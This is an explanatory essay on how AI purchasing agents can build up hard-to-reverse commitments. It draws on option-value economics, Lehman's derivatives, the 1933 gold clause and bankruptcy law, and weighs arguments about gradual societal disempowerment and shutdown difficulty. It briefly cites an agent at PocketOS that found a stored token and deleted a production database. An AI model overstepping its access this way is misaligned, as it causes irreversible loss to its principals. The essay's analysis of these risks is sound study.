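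In the two cases with the most detail, people had removed the safeguards well before the software acted. Knight's decisions in 2003, 2005 and 2012 were each minor. Leaving unused code on a server does no harm if nothing can switch it on, and reusing a switch is safe if the old code has gone. Together, the decisions meant that failing to update one server could cause a disaster. PocketOS kept a token for managing web addresses, which was harmless until an agent could search the files and use it. Someone who reviewed any of these choices separately would have struggled to see the combined risk, as would an approver who sees only the latest purchase.

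Recovery in these cases also depended heavily on whether anyone else would lose by it. Railway could restore a database without taking anything from anyone else. To cancel Knight's trades, the exchange would have had to reverse millions of transactions that were ordinary for the other parties. Most of a purchasing agent's commitments are like Knight's trades, because a supplier loses something when the buyer backs out.

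### What doesn't make the news

None of these cases documents an agent that followed its instructions and whose routine steps slowly built up a position its principal could not easily leave. Knight's trades came from a defect and built up in only 45 minutes. The DN42 charges built up in only a day, outsiders pushed them higher, and there is no public record of the agent's instructions. Luna's repeated candle orders at the San Francisco shop come fairly close, but its instructions were so broad that it is hard to say whether it followed them.

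This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because they are much less likely to become public. The deletion at PocketOS happened at a known time, stopped a business and gave its founder a reason to complain in public. A firm that slowly acquires 90 unwanted software contracts has no comparable event to report. Somebody may notice the contracts at the annual budget review, and the firm will probably negotiate with its vendors in private. The vendors have no reason to complain, since each made an ordinary sale.

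Collections of incidents share this bias because they rely on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, incident 1469, is based on three reports, and the OECD's monitor also draws on the news. The 290 reports of damaged files described earlier have a similar bias.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that in one year ten firms lose a database to an agent and five disclose it publicly, while 1,000 firms find that their agents have built up commitments they don't want and only one discloses it. The public record would then contain five deletions and one case of accumulation, although accumulation was a hundred times as common.

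Slow accumulation could just as easily be both unreported and uncommon. Many firms have only recently let agents buy things, and most shopping products still require approval for each payment. A firm may not regret a twelve-month contract signed in autumn 2026 until well into 2027.

The details of Knight's losses became public because Knight was a listed company in a regulated market and the SEC had the power to investigate. No comparable body tracks the outstanding commitments that firms have made through AI agents. Auditors and finance departments are more likely than reporters to find the first clear case, because they add up what a firm owes.

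## What a lost option is worth, and whether the argument extends to a society

A firm's accounts record what it owes but not the choices it has given up. Once an agent has signed a contract or deleted a file, its principal has fewer ways to act on later information. In the 1970s, economists found a way to value that loss. More recently, some writers on AI have argued that many small acts of delegation could take away a whole society's ability to change course.

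### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that nobody can restore once it is developed. Anyone who expects to learn more has a reason to postpone an irreversible step, even if it looks worthwhile on average today and they don't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

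Suppose a project is equally likely to earn a firm $100,000 or lose it $60,000. If the firm waits, it will learn which outcome to expect and can turn the project down if it would lose money, but the delay will cut the possible gain to $80,000.

| Choice | Good case | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Wait, then commit only in the good case | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| The same, if delay cuts the gain to 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
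| Commit now, with a free exit once the news arrives | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as committing now, because the firm avoids the bad case. But if a competitor would take most of the business while the firm waits, leaving a gain of only 30, the firm should commit at once. The two choices are equally good when the delayed gain is 40.

The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. In the example, a firm that waited but learned nothing could still commit late, for a gain of 80 or a loss of 60, which averages 10. Learning raises the value of waiting from 10 to 40, so the quasi-option value is 30. A firm that overlooked the chance to learn would compare 20 from committing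 now with 10 from waiting, and would wrongly commit now.

The idea applies to purchases as well as to wilderness. The OECD mentions fishing fleets, because a fishing boat has few other uses. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the environmental argument relates to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck described for business investment.

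Committing now with an exit window can be better than waiting. If the firm can leave for a fee *f* when the news is bad, the average is 50 − *f*/2, which beats waiting as long as the fee is below 20. But the news has to arrive before the window closes. A firm that has 14 days to cancel but learns the truth in week three is in the same position as if it had committed with no exit.

Per-step approval can easily miss this. An agent that signs any contract worth more than nothing would sign one worth 20, even though waiting is worth 40. Over a hundred such contracts, the firm would gain 2,000 on average instead of 4,000. The chance of an overall loss would be below 1 per cent if each contract depended on separate news, but if they all depended on whether the firm kept its office, the firm would have an even chance of losing 6,000.

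Arrow and Fisher assumed that the news arrives whether or not anyone commits. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls this "independent learning". But a firm may be able to find out whether software suits it only by using it, so it would learn nothing by waiting and would do better to buy a short trial. If the trial cost 5, showed which case the firm was in and left the gain at 100, the average would be 45.

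The argument is also clearest for all-or-nothing choices. When a firm is instead deciding how much to buy, the prospect of learning more doesn't always make a smaller first order best.

### The advantages of being bound

Giving up an option can itself bring a benefit. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. If the house is worth $20,000 to him, he won't pay $16,500, because the forfeit would raise his total cost to $21,500. A seller who knows about the bet and has no better offer will therefore have to accept $16,000.

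Schelling also points out that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued. Without it, nobody could safely lend to the company or rely on its promises. If buyers could cancel any contract without penalty, suppliers would probably demand payment in advance or charge more.

Take the earlier choice between a twelve-month contract at $1,000 a month and one at $1,200 that the customer can leave on 30 days' notice. A firm that keeps the software all year saves $2,400 by binding itself. If it gives notice after three months, the flexible contract costs $4,800, including the notice period, and the fixed one costs $12,000. With a chance *q* of leaving at that point, the flexible contract is cheaper on average if:

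4,800*q* + 14,400(1 − *q*) < 12,000

This holds when *q* is above 25 per cent. An agent that takes the discount may therefore serve its principal well, and a rule against all long contracts would waste money.

Binding promises can also make delegation safer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) argues that enforceable commitments could let people and small organisations use AI providers whose systems they cannot inspect, while keeping fixed limits on the authority they grant. But it warns that credible commitments can also make threats more credible and sustain harmful coordination. For example, two suppliers whose agents could bind each other to a high price would harm their customers.

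### Small decisions that nobody votes on

The economist Alfred Kahn argued in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966) that choices which are each sensible can add up to a result that the people who made them would have rejected. If a hundred consumers each choose *x*, the market may deliver 100*x*, but Kahn says it is "not necessarily true" that the same consumers would have voted for that outcome (quoted in Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016).

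The loss of passenger trains at Ithaca, New York, first suggested the problem to Alfred Kahn. Travellers usually had good reasons to drive, fly or take the bus, but they still valued having a train in bad weather. The railway earned nothing from people who wanted the service to be available but didn't buy tickets.

Suppose a train service loses $40,000 a year, and a thousand residents would each pay $50 a year to keep it available. Together they value that availability at $50,000, more than the service loses, so closing it is a mistake. But no single resident's trip decides whether the service survives, and ticket sales don't include the $50, so it closes even though every traveller chose sensibly.

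Kahn claims only that the sum of small decisions may be something people didn't want. It may also be exactly what they wanted, as it was in many towns that lost a train too few residents valued.

Kahn's argument applies only partly to a firm's agent, because the hundred software contracts all belong to one principal, who could consider them together and limit the total. In Kahn's example, nobody is in charge of the total. His argument fits better when thousands of firms each use agents and no firm can see or limit what all of them have agreed to.

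### Four premises about a society

The argument for a society extends the one for a single principal. It can be set out in four premises:

1. Many people and firms delegate purchases, contracts and promises to agents.
2. The agents increasingly make agreements with one another.
3. The resulting obligations interlock, so that one firm can perform only if others do.
4. A society that later wants to change course must break most of these obligations at once, at a cost it won't accept.

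If all four premises hold, a society could lose its freedom to change course even if every agent is faithful and each agreement is reasonable on its own. The premises don't require agents to seek power or disobey anyone.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a partly similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the best-known account of gradual loss of control. They expect competition to push firms into handing AI systems more decisions about investments and suppliers, since firms that insist on close human supervision may fall behind. They also argue that a society's institutions can drift away from what people want even while each AI system follows its own instructions.

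They also quote a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because they can complete trades faster. This is close to the second premise, and perhaps to the third.

But in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the change is permanent mainly because AI replaces human work, so people lose the influence they had as workers, taxpayers and customers, and with it the means to reverse the change. That argument would hold even if every contract allowed free cancellation. The paper is therefore good support for the idea that firms will delegate, but it doesn't show that contracts would trap a society.

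They suggest measuring, among other things, how much AI spends without supervision. Like the payment caps described earlier, this measure could leave out most of what the spenders still owe. Measuring outstanding obligations would test the fourth premise more directly.

### How firmly the premises hold

People are delegating more to AI agents, but the shopping products of autumn 2026 still mostly ask a person to approve each payment. Agreements between agents are at an earlier stage. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) concludes that current agents are not reliably efficient at making contracts. The agents broke agreements at a similar rate even when the terms became easier to meet. These failures could slow the spread of contracts between agents, but they could also leave firms with many broken agreements to sort out.

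Interlocking obligations can make an exit easier or harder. Suppose a bakery owes a mill $10,000, the mill owes a haulier $10,000 and the haulier owes the bakery $10,000. If the three firms meet, they can cancel $30,000 of debt without anyone paying anything. Obligations to supply flour or make deliveries are harder to cancel against each other, and getting everyone to agree is harder in a larger group. If fifty firms must all consent to a release and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of consenting, the chance that they all consent is about 8 per cent.

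The fourth premise is the weakest, because a society can often stop making new commitments and let the old ones expire. If firms sign one-year contracts at a steady rate and then stop, the remaining debt after *t* days is roughly ((365 − *t*)/365)² of what it was when they stopped. About a quarter is left after six months, and none after a year. This is slow in an emergency but quick compared with most changes in law. The debt would take much longer to run out if the contracts renewed automatically or were ten-year leases.

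*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar line. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, so dependence, temporary delegation or a finite interruption of control isn't enough. A one-year contract by itself doesn't meet that standard.

Switching off the agents would not solve the problem either, since their principals would remain bound. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes a society that can technically shut down its AI systems but finds it too difficult in practice. Essential services depend on them, people who profit from them lobby to keep them, and nobody can organise a joint shutdown. Most of the difficulty comes from the loss of services, but contracts could add to it, since a firm that shut down its agents might have to pay damages for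 every delivery it then missed.

GideonF also considers laws that give AI systems rights that are hard to revoke, but concedes that a law can usually be changed, so such laws may not make the loss permanent. Ordinary contracts are easier to override than constitutional rights.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they appear, since gradual change gives them time to understand it and they could use AI to help. This objection has some force for contracts, because auditors can add up what a firm owes and see when it is due. It is weaker if firms notice their positions only after the deadlines for exiting have passed, or if they have no complete list of what their agents agreed to.

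A response to that essay, *Also very rough response*, points out that property rights depend on the state to enforce them. Contracts do too, since a vendor can collect an unpaid fee from an unwilling customer only because a court will order payment. So if a whole society wanted to leave a set of contracts, its legislature could change the rules, provided it still had the power and the will to do so.

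Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that each change reinforces the next. In his view, people also organise, protest and change the rules, as American screenwriters did when they bargained for limits on the use of AI. Buyers stuck in contracts might likewise demand longer exit windows. But Jedlička accepts that early choices can become hard to reverse because of sunk costs and the need for everyone to coordinate. For example, the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges (the distance between the rails) before the Civil War.

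Even that arrangement proved reversible. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways across the American South moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track over the same two days so that their trains could run on the northern network.

### Lehman's derivative trades

The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers shows the damage a lack of preparation can do. When the investment bank filed on 15 September 2008, it was party to more than 900,000 derivative trades under about 6,000 master agreements. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Many of Lehman's customers had used these trades to protect themselves against losses elsewhere.

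American bankruptcy law normally stops counterparties from ending contracts just because a company has filed for bankruptcy. Derivatives are largely exempt, so most of Lehman's counterparties could end their trades, and many did within weeks. They then had to replace the lost trades while markets were falling. The two sides also had to agree on what each terminated trade had been worth. Some disputes over these values lasted for years, and the estate was still paying creditors more than a decade later.

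Lehman's restructuring advisers estimated in late 2008 that the disorderly bankruptcy filing had destroyed up to $75 billion of value. That figure is at best a rough guide to the cost of ending the derivatives contracts, because it covers the whole company and the advisers had an interest in showing how badly the process had begun.

Closing out one part of the portfolio went much better. Lehman had about 66,000 interest-rate swaps, with a face value of $9 trillion, at the London clearing house LCH.Clearnet. A clearing house stands between the two sides of every trade, so it could see all these positions together. It offset and hedged the risks, then auctioned what remained to other banks. The process took about three weeks and used only part of the collateral Lehman had posted.

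The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the clearing house had the simplest and most standard trades. But it shows how much easier it is to exit with a complete record, a common form of contract and someone in charge of the total. Contracts between AI agents may have none of these. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* notes that agents can agree on duties that change, special conditions and assurances of quality as well as prices. Two promises of "prompt" service won't offset each other the way two standard swaps can.

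Lehman's bankruptcy also provides a clear example of an option to exit that expired. The company Metavante stopped paying Lehman under an interest-rate swap but didn't end the contract, apparently hoping that rates would move in its favour. In September 2009, a bankruptcy judge ruled that Metavante had waited too long and could no longer use Lehman's bankruptcy as a reason to end the swap.

### Releasing many debtors at once

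Legislatures have cancelled contract terms on a large scale. Before the 1930s, many American bonds and mortgages had a gold clause entitling the lender to payment in gold or its equivalent. On 5 June 1933, Congress declared these clauses contrary to public policy and allowed debtors to pay in ordinary dollars. Estimates commonly put the affected debts at around $100 billion, more than the American economy produced in a year.

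The government then raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. Without the resolution, a debtor who owed $1,000 under a gold clause would have had to pay about $1,693.

In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1935), a bondholder demanded $38.10 for an interest coupon with a face value of $22.50. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that he was entitled to only $22.50. The majority held that private parties could not use a contract to put themselves beyond Congress's power over money. It also considered what would happen to the whole economy if debtors had to pay $1.69 for every dollar they owed while receiving their own income in ordinary dollars.

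A court can't take that last step in an ordinary contract dispute, because it looks at one contract at a time. Congress could consider the total because it was making a rule for everyone, and the Court could then consider the total when it judged that rule.

Under the resolution, debtors still had to repay every dollar they had borrowed, but lenders lost the protection they had bargained for. In a related case, the Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the gold promise in the government's own bonds, although the bondholder recovered nothing because he had not shown a loss.

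Bankruptcy can release one debtor at a time. Under section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company in bankruptcy can, with the court's approval, reject contracts that both sides still have to perform. Rejection counts as a breach, so the other party can claim damages, but it usually has to share the available money with other unsecured creditors.

The firm still has $852,000 to pay on the 90 locked software contracts. If the vendors claim the full amount and unsecured creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar, the firm pays $170,400 and the vendors lose $681,600. Under the procedural rules, a single motion can reject up to 100 contracts with different parties. A separate provision limits a landlord's claim for future rent to about $90,000 for a three-year lease at $7,500 a month with most of its term left.

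This is a drastic way to end unwanted subscriptions, because the whole business comes under court supervision, the company has to pay lawyers, and suppliers may refuse it credit afterwards. Rejection also doesn't undo every commitment. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a company could not use rejection to take back a trademark licence it had already granted.

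These examples count strongly against the idea that contracts alone could bind a society permanently. They are much less reassuring to a firm that wants to leave next week, or to the lenders and vendors who bear the loss.

### Debts between members of a society, and things that no longer exist

Adding up every firm's unwind cost would exaggerate the cost to society. If a bakery pays a mill $1,000 to cancel an order, the mill gains the $1,000 that the bakery loses. Society loses only the wasted flour, the time spent on the cancellation, and any equipment the mill bought for the order and can't use elsewhere.

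Most of the $852,000 the firm owes for software is likewise a transfer to vendors. The transfer leads to a wider loss if the payments bankrupt the firm, or if the vendors have borrowed against the income and fail when it stops. The danger of interlocking contracts therefore depends partly on how many firms lack the reserves to absorb a missed payment.

Destroyed assets are different because nobody receives what the owner loses. Congress could change the meaning of a gold clause, but it couldn't restore a deleted archive.

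The last copy can also disappear when each copy has a different owner. Suppose a thousand libraries let their agents delete an obscure journal if another library has it, and all the agents rely on the same outdated catalogue. The rule is sensible for each library, but it can lead the agents to delete every copy, which none of the libraries would have voted for.

People have come close to doing this without AI. Nicholson Baker's *Double Fold* (2001) describes how American libraries replaced bound newspapers with microfilm and threw away the originals, until complete runs of some papers became very rare. Baker was campaigning to save the originals, and many librarians disputed his account of why libraries discarded them. But the libraries made these decisions over decades, which gave him time to buy some of the surviving volumes.

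A society can also lose the people who know how to manage without the agents. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets its point of no return at the stage when rebuilding human expertise has become too expensive for institutions to attempt. This argument is separate from the one about contracts, which expire whether or not anyone has kept the skills.

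### What agents change about an old problem

Staff have always committed their employers in small steps. Buyers sign renewals, sales representatives promise discounts, and clerks throw away files. Lehman's traders built up hundreds of thousands of positions long before companies had AI purchasing agents. In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim says critics could reasonably object that the wider loss of control isn't new either. Even a large majority of citizens can't quickly force a company to switch off a data centre.

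The objection is right about the mechanism. Exit windows close for human buyers too, and courts would treat their contracts in much the same way. Any difference has to come from how fast agents work, how many commitments they can make and how similar they are to one another.

The faster an agent acts, the more builds up before someone checks. If a firm reviews its contracts every 20 working days, a buyer who signs one a month adds one contract between reviews, while the agent in the earlier example adds 20. The firm could restore the old level of control by reviewing the agent's work every day. For software that trades as fast as Knight's did, no human review would be frequent enough. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect AI labour in general to be too fast, large and complex for people to supervise closely.

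The number of commitments may grow because each one becomes cheaper to make. Suppose a human buyer needs two hours, at $50 an hour, to arrange a contract. A purchase that would save the firm $60 isn't worth the $100 of work. If an agent can arrange it for $1, the purchase becomes worthwhile, and so do thousands like it. The buyer's wages had limited the number of contracts, though no one intended them to.

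Agents could also make contracts easier to leave. They can track deadlines, send withdrawal notices and negotiate with several vendors at once. If a firm's agent is as good at cancelling as it is at buying, the firm may end up with fewer unwanted contracts than it had with human buyers. Whether that happens depends partly on vendors, who have an obvious reason to make buying easier for agents than cancelling.

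*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) applies the earlier reasoning about irreversible steps to a whole society. Even if each action had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible loss, a billion independent actions would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. This calculation doesn't measure how serious the loss would be, and people who make more decisions also make more irreversible mistakes.

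The hardest difference to dismiss is that agents are similar to one another. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of badly overcommitting themselves in a given year. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 firms will get into trouble, give or take 20. Vendors can renegotiate with them, and the bankruptcy courts can deal with the worst cases. If all the firms use agents that make the same mistake at the same time, there is a 99 per cent chance that none gets into trouble and a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 do.

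The average is 100 firms in both cases, but in the second, all the firms need to leave their contracts at the same time. They would be selling the same surplus stock and asking the same vendors for relief. Human buyers also copy one another, as in a panic, so agents would add to an existing danger. The agent records described earlier don't show how often agents at separate firms make the same ordinary purchasing mistake.
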